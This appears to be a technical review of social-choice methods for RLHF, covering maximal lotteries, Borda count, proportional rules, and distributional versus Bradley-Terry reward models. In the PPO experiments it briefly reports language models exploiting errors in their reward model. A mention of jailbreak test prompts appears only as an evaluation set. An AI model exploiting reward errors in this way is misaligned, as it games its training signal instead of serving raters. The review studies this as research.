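$$\frac{L}{\ell}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Sometimes no single answer can win at least half the votes against every rival, but some random mixture of answers always can, on average. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average. When one answer beats all others, the lottery always picks it. For Cooke's three composers, it picks each a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model towards such a lottery by making it compete against other versions of itself.

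The proof for the Borda count uses the bound twice, so its guarantee is the square of the other.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With one comparison per rater, no rule can guarantee less distortion than maximal lotteries. The Borda count's worst-case distortion is below its upper bound, but for large β it is at least about twice that of maximal lotteries.

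These are worst cases, so they don't show which rule does better on a particular population. Suppose raters in the running example always pick the answer they value more. When C is available, the maximal lottery still chooses A, but the Borda count chooses B, which has the higher mean.

Gölz and colleagues find a more serious failure when training keeps the language model close to its starting point, as it normally does. Suppose β = 10 and almost everyone values a popular answer at 1, a decent one at 0.1 and a niche one at 0. One rater in 5,000 values the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0. Against the popular answer, the decent answer wins about 2.2 comparisons in 10,000 and the niche answer about 2.5. If nearly all comparisons involve the popular answer, Bradley-Terry therefore scores the niche answer above the decent one. This error matters if the starting model almost never writes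 the popular answer, because the trained model is then limited to the other two and gives the niche one. The mean utility is about 500 times lower than if it gave the decent one.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". One of them, Haghtalab, also co-wrote the original result. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, and they focus on the mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the language model would write before RLHF. The example above depends on that mismatch. A developer can reduce it by collecting comparisons between the model's own answers, although Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of answers have the same distribution.

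Collecting more comparisons from each rater could also help. Halpern and colleagues report that in models where utility is a weighted sum of known features, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the distribution of rater types under mild further conditions, while one is not. A developer could then optimise mean utility, Nash welfare or any other objective, provided the model uses the right features.

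### Asking how much raters care

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should ask raters directly how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Their main theorem is that no algorithm given only comparisons can always choose the better model, because comparisons don't show how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to an improvement on another. Suppose one language model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another polishes the wording of two other answers. The first model wins one comparison and the second wins two, however much the medical error matters.

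To measure strength of preference, the researchers asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labellers said this took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing an answer. The researchers then compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains on these amounts.

In the cleanest test, two language models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In full training on the real labels, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% with DPO. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with larger payments, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, with 66.7% against 55.6%.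 This pattern would be expected if the payments shifted effort from minor improvements to major ones.

This is good evidence that people can report, at least roughly, how much an improvement matters, but much weaker evidence that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum aim to serve a single preference, the developer's, and don't try to aggregate raters' preferences.

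Their method also divides each labeller's payments by that labeller's standard deviation. If the majority's payments were typically around 0.1 and the minority's around 0.9, this would make the two groups' preferences equally strong and bring back the 60 to 40 vote. Without the division, labellers who are richer or freer with imaginary money would count for more. With or without it, the payments don't measure how much an answer matters to one person compared with another.

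A defender of mean utility can accept this and treat the common scale as a rule of fairness, because giving every rater the same range or standard deviation gives them similar influence. This is reasonable, but the developer should then describe the result as a weighted vote, not a measurement of welfare.

### What the axioms show

Social choice theorists judge rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. No rule satisfies every axiom, so choosing one for language models means deciding which failures matter there.

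*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) criticises Bradley-Terry with an example that has the same rankings as A, B and C. Three of five people like blue best, but Bradley-Terry gives red the highest score because the other two rank blue last. Without green, blue would win. Green is nobody's favourite, so its presence arguably shouldn't affect the choice between blue and red. Maximal lotteries choose blue with or without green.

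In the running example, however, this supposed failure leads the Borda count to pick the answer with the higher mean. The minority ranks C between B and A, which suggests that it strongly prefers B, while the majority ranks nothing between A and B. *Aggregation* describes a weaker axiom that the Borda count satisfies, under which the choice between two answers may depend on how many other answers each rater ranks between them.

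The hint's reliability depends on the set of answers, though. Replacing C with an answer that the majority ranks between A and B and the minority ranks last moves A from 0.2 points per rater behind B to 0.8 ahead. Since a language model generates the answers, the outcome can depend on which ones it happens to produce.

Near-duplicates make this problem worse. With only A, B and C, B wins the Borda count. If we add three paraphrases of B that raters can't tell apart from the original, A wins with an average of 3.0 points against B's 2.9, although nobody's preferences have changed.

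Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding near-copies of answers to the data can change how the usual Bradley-Terry fit, with a small penalty on large scores, ranks the answers. They also tested the fit on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate three types of rater. Descriptions that focused on romance got the highest average reward at first, but after near-copies were added, those that focused on art did.

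The remedy weights each answer by the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, and multiplies each comparison's loss by both answers' weights. In one diagram, an answer starts with a weight of 0.375, and adding a near-copy raises the combined weight only slightly, to 0.42. With these weights, the average rewards for each topic stayed roughly the same in the Paris test. The method needs a sensible measure of distance between answers. If the measure places a correct dosage and an incorrect one close together, the method will weight them as if they were redundant.

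Maximal lotteries ignore exact duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues note that answers that are merely very similar can still change the lottery.

If every rater prefers one answer to another, the Borda count always ranks the preferred answer higher, but a reward model that has to score all answers with the same few features may not. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this failure can happen when rewards are weighted sums of features, for Bradley-Terry and many other training losses.

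In a small example, each answer has two features, length and accuracy. Raters care mostly about length, and 60% prefer longer answers while 40% prefer shorter ones. When two answers are the same length, all raters prefer the more accurate one.

| Answer | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0.1 |
| Third | 1 | −1 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0 |

Everyone prefers the second answer to the first. On every other pair, 60% of raters prefer the longer answer, whether it is longer by one unit or by ten. To match those votes, the third answer's score must be well above the first two, but its one extra unit of length adds too little. The best Bradley-Terry fit compensates with a negative weight on accuracy, about −0.18, and a weight of about 0.05 on length. It therefore scores the second answer below the first, even though every rater prefers the second.

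This exact failure may be rare in a large network, which has far more features and can adjust them during training. But it shows that the Borda result describes an ideal reward model, and that a real one can do worse than any ordinary voting rule. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that earlier researchers restored such guarantees by adapting a voting rule to rewards of this kind instead of minimising a loss.

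### Giving each group its share

When raters choose between two answers, A and B, unrestricted RLHF and NLHF both switch from always giving B to always giving A as the share preferring A rises from 49% to 51%. Kim and colleagues consider this unfair to the losing side and too sensitive to small errors in the shares. They want an answer's probability to reflect the fraction of raters who like it best.

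Random dictatorship draws a rater at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so each answer's probability equals the share of raters who rank it first. Raters can't gain by lying about their favourite, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the rule as its main example of one that rewards honesty. But the number of raters who rank each answer first can't be worked out from the shares who prefer one answer to the other in each pair.

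Kim and colleagues instead use the upper limit on the share of raters whose favourite is a given answer. This limit is the answer's lowest share against any rival, and they make each answer's probability proportional to it. For A, B and C, the limits are 60%, 40% and 0%, so the probabilities match the groups' sizes exactly. If raters split evenly on all three pairs, each limit is 50% and each answer gets a probability of one third, even if one of them is nobody's favourite.

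The rule also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a fraction w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. For a group of 40%, the limit is 70%, which is fairly loose.

Representing groups proportionally makes a policy's choices less popular overall. On the film rankings, policies from RLHF and NLHF beat a randomly chosen film 78% and 77% of the time, but left the supporters of some films with nothing. The proportional rule won only 60% of the time, but on average it gave the worst-treated group 49% of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee every group a share and also always choose an answer that beats all others by majority vote. They offer a setting that moves gradually from one goal to the other, so the developer must decide how much weight to give each.

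### Separate answers for separate users

Many services have some information about their users, such as custom instructions or saved conversations, and can give different people different answers. In the running example, separate models reach a mean utility of 0.72, which is higher than any single answer or mixture can achieve.

But groups usually overlap. A user may be a doctor, a beginner at programming and someone who likes short answers. Ten such traits give up to 1,024 combinations, and training a model for each combination would leave very little data per model. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use one comparison per user to train a single policy that takes all of a user's groups into account. With enough data, this policy gives every group the same distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population. If nearly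 all members of a group share a favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1.

A strong guarantee can require a great deal of data. With four possible answers, ten groups and about 10,000 users in a given group, Brodkey and colleagues' formula guarantees only that no fixed alternative would win more than about 75% of comparisons within that group. Their experiments are more encouraging. They used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured utility on held-out ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. Ratings of four coffees are very different from open-ended conversation, but they came from people, so the test uses measured preference strengths, which are usually assumed.

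Personalisation has drawbacks that are not reflected in these figures. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. It also can't satisfy preferences about what other people receive, which *Aggregation* calls "nosy" preferences. Giving B to the 40% who value A at 0 solves the problem if they find A unhelpful. But if their reason is that A explains how to build a bomb, they will still object when the model gives it to the other 60%.

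## How distributional reward models compare with Bradley-Terry in experiments

A distributional reward model is worth its extra complexity only if it estimates what raters want better than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same votes, or if a language model trained on its rewards behaves better. Few experiments compare the two cleanly. Some give the distributional model extra data, and others use a weak baseline.

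The baseline's labels also affect the comparison, because a Bradley-Terry model can train on either pair shares, often called soft labels, or majority labels. If the new model trains on shares and the baseline on majority labels, part of any gain may come from the labels. Of the four sets of experiments in the table, only the one by Fang and colleagues tests both kinds of label.

| Work | Base model | Training data | Closest baseline | Baseline's labels |
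|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3, 1B to 8B | Four datasets with several votes per pair | Bradley-Terry | Pair shares and majority labels |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 130,000 pairs | Bradley-Terry | One winner per pair |
| Wang and colleagues | Frozen 8B reward model | 569,000 rated answers, or 273,000 pairs | A model fitted to ratings | Ratings |
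| *RewardUQ* | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | 62,000 to 273,000 pairs | Other Bradley-Terry models with error bars | One winner per pair |

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer the higher score. It doesn't measure how well the model predicts the split among raters. If 70% of raters prefer A, a model that predicts 70% and one that predicts 99% both score A higher, and both match about 70% of individual votes. Predicting a distribution of rewards can therefore raise accuracy only indirectly, by helping the network learn which answer is better.

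*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports the cleanest comparison, in an ablation. Its ordinal model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32B model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. Each training pair had only a winner and a loser, so the ordinal loss's advantage can't come from recorded disagreement.

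The advantage was smaller against a better baseline. In a test on role-play conversations with a 7B model, experts labelled each answer good, normal or bad. One Bradley-Terry variant used these labels to give more weight to pairs with a larger quality gap, up to ten times as much for a good answer paired with a bad one. The table gives the average of pair accuracy and three measures of whether the top and bottom answers were ranked correctly.

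| Model | Role-play data only | General data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by quality gap | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

When both models used the quality labels, the ordinal model led by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Without the labels, it barely beat the weighted Bradley-Terry model, and with general data added, its pair accuracy was lower (74.4% against 75.3%). The test set had 500 questions, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean very little.

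Fang and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with a model that learns a normal distribution, with its own mean and variance, for each answer's reward. They trained the second model with and without anchor labels, which came from either the existing reward model Skywork or one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. The next table shows their results for the 1B model, averaged over the four training datasets. RewardBench is a standard test set for reward models, and PPE Preference contains 16,038 pairs for testing agreement with human preferences.

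| Model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, pair shares | 64.3% | 57.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.4% | 57.8% |
| Normal, no anchors | 63.3% | 57.2% |
| Normal, Skywork anchors | 71.3% | 58.3% |
| Normal, DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 67.7% | 57.4% |
| Normal, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 68.3% | 57.5% |

Learning a variance without anchors didn't help on average. Fang and colleagues note that an earlier thesis by Evan Frick also found normal and Bradley-Terry models comparable. Results varied by setting, though. With an 8B model trained on MultiPref, the normal model scored 78.3% on RewardBench and Bradley-Terry scored 72.6%, but on PPE Preference they were nearly equal, at 60.9% and 60.4%.

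Anchors raised average RewardBench accuracy by 3 to 7 points over Bradley-Terry with pair shares. Much of this gain comes from MultiPref, where the 1B Bradley-Terry model scored 44.7%, worse than guessing. Without that dataset, the gain is 0.6 to 1.9 points. Larger models had much better baselines on MultiPref but still gained from anchors. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, and the 8B model's from 72.6% to between 80.7% and 83.1%.

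But the models also learned a stronger judge's preferences from the anchor labels, which the Bradley-Terry baselines didn't get. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so training a model partly on its labels should improve the model whether or not it predicts a variance. A fairer control would train a Bradley-Terry model to predict the same anchor labels from its single score. On PPE Preference, where the DeepSeek judges score only 58% to 59%, their anchors hardly helped.

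Wang and colleagues report a larger gain for their diffusion model, which generates 32 possible rewards for each answer. It averages 66.2 across six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, which predicts ratings on several attributes, and 64.1 for QRM, which predicts quantiles of the reward. They say all three models used the same data and backbone, so they attribute the gain to the new output head.

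The diffusion model's largest lead, however, is on the RMB benchmark, where the scores don't seem comparable. RMB tests both pairs of answers and choices among several. The diffusion model's 78.0 covers only the pairs, but ArmoRM's 64.6 matches its average over both parts in the breakdown in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*. ArmoRM averages 72.5 on the pairs alone. Excluding RMB, the average scores are 63.9 for the diffusion model, 61.9 for ArmoRM and 64.7 for QRM, so the diffusion model's lead over ArmoRM halves and QRM moves ahead of both.

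ArmoRM also isn't a Bradley-Terry model. The nearest Bradley-Terry baseline is FsfairX, whose frozen network produces the description of each answer that the diffusion model uses. Without RMB, FsfairX averages 63.1, which is 0.8 points below the diffusion model trained on ratings and 0.2 points below the one trained on pairs. Even these small gaps could come from the extra training data. Wang and colleagues also tuned the diffusion model on RewardBench v2, one of the benchmarks in the average. To isolate the effect of the diffusion head, they could have trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry head on the same frozen network and the same 273,000 pairs.

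### Calibration against pair shares

A model that predicts a 70% share should be right about 70% of the time on such pairs. The Brier score measures this together with accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the predicted share and the actual vote, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every pair gives 0.25. These are the Brier scores for the same 1B models:

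| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.258 | 0.282 |
| Bradley-Terry, pair shares | 0.232 | 0.257 |
| Normal, no anchors | 0.239 | 0.261 |
| Normal, with anchors | 0.208–0.220 | 0.247–0.250 |

Switching from majority labels to pair shares accounts for about three quarters of the improvement from the worst Bradley-Terry model to the anchored models on PPE Preference, and for half to two thirds on RewardBench. Using shares requires no extra votes if a dataset already has several per pair, so a comparison with only a majority-label baseline would greatly overstate the new model's contribution.

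On PPE Preference, even the anchored models are barely better than always predicting 50%. Larger models do better. With the 8B model trained on MultiPref, the scores are 0.275 for majority labels, 0.234 for pair shares, 0.233 for the normal model and 0.228 to 0.232 with anchors.

These experiments provide little evidence about the most divisive answers. Fang and colleagues discarded every pair on which the votes split evenly. When half of all raters would prefer each answer, four raters split two to two 37.5% of the time, so this removed many of the pairs most useful for modeling disagreement. In PersonalLLM, one of the four datasets, the ten "raters" are reward models.

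*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* measures error against the share of raters who prefer each answer. It reports that a small set of reward functions achieves lower squared error than the best possible single deterministic reward. That baseline predicts 100% for one answer in every pair. On the paper's version of MultiPref, where the majority averages 63% of the votes, the baseline's squared error must be at least 0.137, while predicting 50% for every pair would give at most 0.065. A set of functions can therefore beat this baseline without beating a Bradley-Terry model, which can predict any share between 0 and 100%.

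The ordinal model's calibration test has a weak baseline, Qwen2.5-32B without reward training. The test measured the gap between a model's confidence and how often it correctly rated an answer as good, normal or bad. The gap was 26.7% for the baseline, 10.6% for the ordinal model and 5.2% with quality labels. Reward training clearly helped, but it might have helped a Bradley-Terry model as well. The test also used checked quality labels instead of the share of raters who preferred each answer, so a model could do well on it without predicting disagreement.

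### Closeness to the full spread of human scores

Wang and colleagues compared the diffusion model's rewards with human ratings in HelpSteer2, where several people rated the same answer from 0 to 4. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's probability has to move, on average, to match another. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 rating points, compared with 1.03 both for predicting the same overall mix of ratings for every answer and for predicting a single rating per answer.

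The diffusion model therefore learned something about how ratings vary from answer to answer. The evidence is mixed for correctness, where the model had the lowest Wasserstein distance (0.85, against 1.02 for the overall mix of ratings) but the overall mix was closer on the other two distance measures. None of the baselines predicted a different spread for each answer, so the test can't show that diffusion beats a normal or categorical model. With only a few ratings per answer, even the true distribution would be some distance from the observed one.

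The model also produced separate clusters of rewards more often when people disagreed. It did so for 38% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart, 56% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. The association is real, but clusters are only a weak signal of disagreement. About 43% of all answers had ratings at least two points apart, compared with about 53% of the answers for which the model produced separate clusters.

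It is also unclear what the samples represent. By default, the model uses guidance, which computes the output with and without the text and multiplies the difference by seven. With a multiplier of one, it would sample from the distribution it learned, but accuracy on RewardBench v2 falls from 65.6% to 57.6%. Using 100 denoising steps instead of ten, which should follow the learned distribution more closely, lowers accuracy to 49.4%. The spread of rewards under the default settings therefore can't be read as a direct estimate of how raters differ, though the rewards themselves may be useful.

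### Abstaining when unsure

A reward model can leave difficult pairs to a person. Wang and colleagues ranked RMB's pairs by how often the order of the two answers changed across the diffusion model's sampled rewards. Dropping the most uncertain 30% raised accuracy on helpfulness from 80.8% to 88.1%. The model was right on about 64% of the dropped pairs, so the pairs it was uncertain about were indeed harder. Across five tasks with checkable answers, dropping the same fraction raised the average score by 2.8 points.

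A developer can also make a Bradley-Terry model abstain by dropping the pairs with the smallest score gaps, where its predicted share is near 50%. The experiment didn't include this baseline, so it doesn't show whether the distribution improves on it.

*RewardUQ* studies a different kind of uncertainty, estimation error, using Bradley-Terry models with intervals around their scores. It calls a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. To compare methods, it uses the score

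$$\frac{c_T}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{c_F}{(1-a)+0.2a}$$

where a is accuracy and c_T and c_F are the fractions of all pairs on which the model is confidently right and confidently wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs, with 40% confidently right and 2% confidently wrong. Its score is 0.476 − 0.056, or 0.42. A model with the same accuracy and no intervals would be confident every time and score 0.40. A high score is therefore not enough to show that the intervals are useful, and the point estimate belongs in the comparison.

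The experiments compared four methods, trained on three datasets and tested on RewardBench. The Bayesian last layer usually did best, but an ensemble of output heads did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Both methods improved considerably when they started from a network already trained as a reward model.

The intervals had calibration errors below 0.01, but the measure penalises an interval only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so an interval from 0 to 100% would get a perfect score. The paper also leaves out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods would produce a better language model.

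### Language models trained on the rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which some raters were told to prefer helpful answers and others to judge harm. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. Scoring answers by a low quantile of the predicted reward made the distributional models less likely to prefer the harmful answer. With such data, the predicted reward for a harmful but useful answer has a wide spread, and the low quantile reflects the raters who objected to the answer.

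This was a good demonstration that a spread can contain information that the mean does not. But the main disagreement came from the instructions, and the developers knew which comparisons followed which instructions. They could also have trained one Bradley-Terry model for each set of instructions and required an answer to do well on both.

Fang and colleagues tested more recent models in two ways. They generated up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts with Llama-3.2-1B and used each reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt. They also trained the same language model on the rewards with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They scored the results with UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model.

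The anchored models did best in both tests. The two Bradley-Terry models and the normal model without anchors performed similarly when picking answers. During PPO, language models trained with the majority-label Bradley-Terry model or the normal model without anchors soon got worse as they exploited errors in the rewards. Learning a variance without anchors therefore did not prevent exploitation in these experiments. The paper doesn't report the same rapid decline for Bradley-Terry with pair shares, so better labels may give some protection.

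The judge in this experiment, UltraRM, is a single reward model, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the answers or that minorities would be better served. The anchored models had also learned from other strong judges, whose judgments may match UltraRM's for reasons unrelated to variance. Fang and colleagues found that picking answers by a lower quantile gave better results. UltraRM gives each answer one score and doesn't represent a separate minority of raters, so this suggests that the learned spread partly reflects how unreliable the predicted reward is.

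Wang and colleagues trained an 8B language model with PPO on 62,880 prompts, using three different rewards. GPT-4.1 judged the results on two benchmarks.

| Reward | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX (Bradley-Terry) | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Diffusion | 2.0 | 74.8 |

The diffusion reward did best, but it led FsfairX by only 0.7 and 1.2 points, and the paper gives no margins of error for these results. The researchers also averaged the 32 samples and 19 attributes into one number before PPO training, so PPO never used the distribution, and any gain came from a better point estimate.

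They did use the spread in another test, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean reward before picking the best of several answers. This helped in every setting, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 points. Liu and colleagues similarly found that picking the answer with the highest lower confidence bound can work better than picking the one with the highest point estimate. Their interval represents estimation error, so this result supports caution about missing data rather than modelling disagreement.

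### Computing costs

Predicting a distribution doesn't have to take much extra compute. The ordinal model took 6.9 hours to train on 32 GPUs, compared with 7.3 hours for Bradley-Terry. It scored the test data in 2.1 minutes instead of 5.5, mainly because standard software for running language models supports the ordinal model without changes. Optimising the Bradley-Terry model's software could probably narrow that gap.

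The diffusion model takes 64 milliseconds to score an answer, 1.63 times as long as FsfairX. Halving the number of denoising steps reduces the ratio to 1.38 but lowers the average benchmark score by 0.3 points for the version trained on ratings and 0.9 for the one trained on pairs. Generating 32 rewards takes barely longer than generating one, because the processor handles them in parallel.

Sets of reward functions can require more compute and storage, especially if the developer wants a language model for each function, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes. Eight functions would then require training and storing eight language models. *RewardUQ* limited two of its four methods to networks of at most 4B parameters because of the compute those methods require.

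### Why Bradley-Terry works in practice

Bradley-Terry's success is puzzling in light of voting theory, because its ranking can break most of the standard rules for combining votes. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on how developers collect data. They assume each pair of answers to a prompt gets exactly one vote, since a second vote would double the labelling cost.

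Bradley-Terry then ranks answers by their number of wins, as it does with majority labels. An answer that beats all n − 1 others has more wins than any other answer can have, so it comes first. If the votes form a consistent ranking, the answers have n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0 wins, and Bradley-Terry recovers the whole ranking. Because every recorded win is 100 to 0, an answer that beats every other can't lose the Borda count, as it can with pair shares.

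The guarantee applies to the recorded votes, not to the population behind them. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and a different person votes on each pair. A then wins both recorded votes only 36% of the time. A neural network also combines votes on similar answers to different prompts, so its fit again depends on the share of votes each answer gets in a pair. Both points limit how much the theorem explains about large reward models.

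Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental". They suggest that developers who collect several votes per pair train on the majority label to preserve this agreement. This is sensible for finding majority winners, but it discards the vote shares, and it made calibration worse in Fang and colleagues' experiments. Xiao and colleagues also show that neither version gives every group of raters a fair share of the language model's answers.

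Many uses of a reward model need only the order of the answers, which Bradley-Terry provides. Picking the best of 64 answers depends only on which one gets the highest score, and benchmark accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher. When each prompt has two answers, Bradley-Terry can also fit any split among raters short of unanimity. A distributional model reduced to its mean has no automatic advantage in any of these cases.

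Bradley-Terry is also a good choice when the shares of raters preferring each answer nearly satisfy its assumptions, because extra variances or reward functions give the network more ways to fit noise. When raters fall into groups with different preferences, Bradley-Terry can still find an acceptable answer, but it can't identify which answers the same people would dislike, or which two answers would together satisfy the most users. Benchmarks based on separate pairs don't test either ability.

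### The missing test of probabilistic inversion

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that applies IPF or PARFUM to a language-model reward model. The risk-analysis studies used small panels and short lists of items. Only one tested new items on new raters, and none compared inversion with Bradley-Terry on the same held-out votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* has the most similar aim. It also fits a distribution of reward functions to the share of raters who prefer each response in a pair, but it trains the functions instead of reweighting simulated raters.

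A first test could use little compute because it wouldn't need a language model. The film data used by Kim and colleagues contain complete rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. An analyst could give inversion and Bradley-Terry only the pair shares from half of these people, then test how well each method predicts the other half's first choices. They could also test how well each predicts that someone who prefers one film to another will share a third preference. Because the full rankings are known, this would show how much of inversion's result comes from the data and how much from its starting sample.

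A suitable experiment for a reward model might use 200 prompts with five answers each. If 300 raters each compared all ten pairs of answers for 20 prompts, they would produce 60,000 votes, 30 for each pair. Raters should be able to mark ties and should repeat some comparisons a few weeks later. The researchers would set aside 50 prompts and 100 raters before fitting anything, which would give them about 5,000 votes by new raters on new prompts for testing.

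Inversion needs few attributes, because simulated raters with random weights on thousands of network outputs hardly resemble real people. A model like ArmoRM could supply 19 attribute scores for each answer. If differences between answers were spread evenly over those attributes, the most similar of 10,000 simulated raters would agree with a given real rater on about three quarters of pairs, compared with 52% for 4,096 network outputs.

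The baselines should include Bradley-Terry trained on pair shares, both with the same 19 attributes and with the full network. Otherwise a poor result for inversion could mean that the attributes leave out something important. Mixed logit, which also gives each rater different weights but allows for careless choices, should use the same attributes. A normal model and a pairwise-calibrated set would show whether a neural method can recover the distribution without the attributes.

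The first measurement should be the Brier score on held-out votes. Suppose the true share is 70%, inversion predicts it exactly, and Bradley-Terry predicts 64%, an error similar to those in the bus example. About 1,800 independent votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in scores at the usual 5% level. If Bradley-Terry were off by one percentage point instead, it would take about 66,000. A real experiment would need more votes because votes from the same person are correlated.

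The researchers should also test predictions about individual raters, such as each rater's favourite among five answers, or whether someone who chose the shorter answer once will do so again. A distribution of utility functions should help most with these predictions. If mixed logit predicts these patterns as well as inversion does, the benefit comes from the variation in weights, and a developer has little reason to prefer reweighting.

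Finally, each method would choose answers for the held-out prompts under the same rule, such as picking the answer whose 10th-percentile score is highest, and the new raters would judge those answers on a scale with agreed reference points. The researchers should fix the rule and the starting distribution before seeing the judgments, then repeat the analysis with other starting distributions. If the chosen answers change but the fit to the votes doesn't, the choice depends more on the analyst's assumptions than on the raters.
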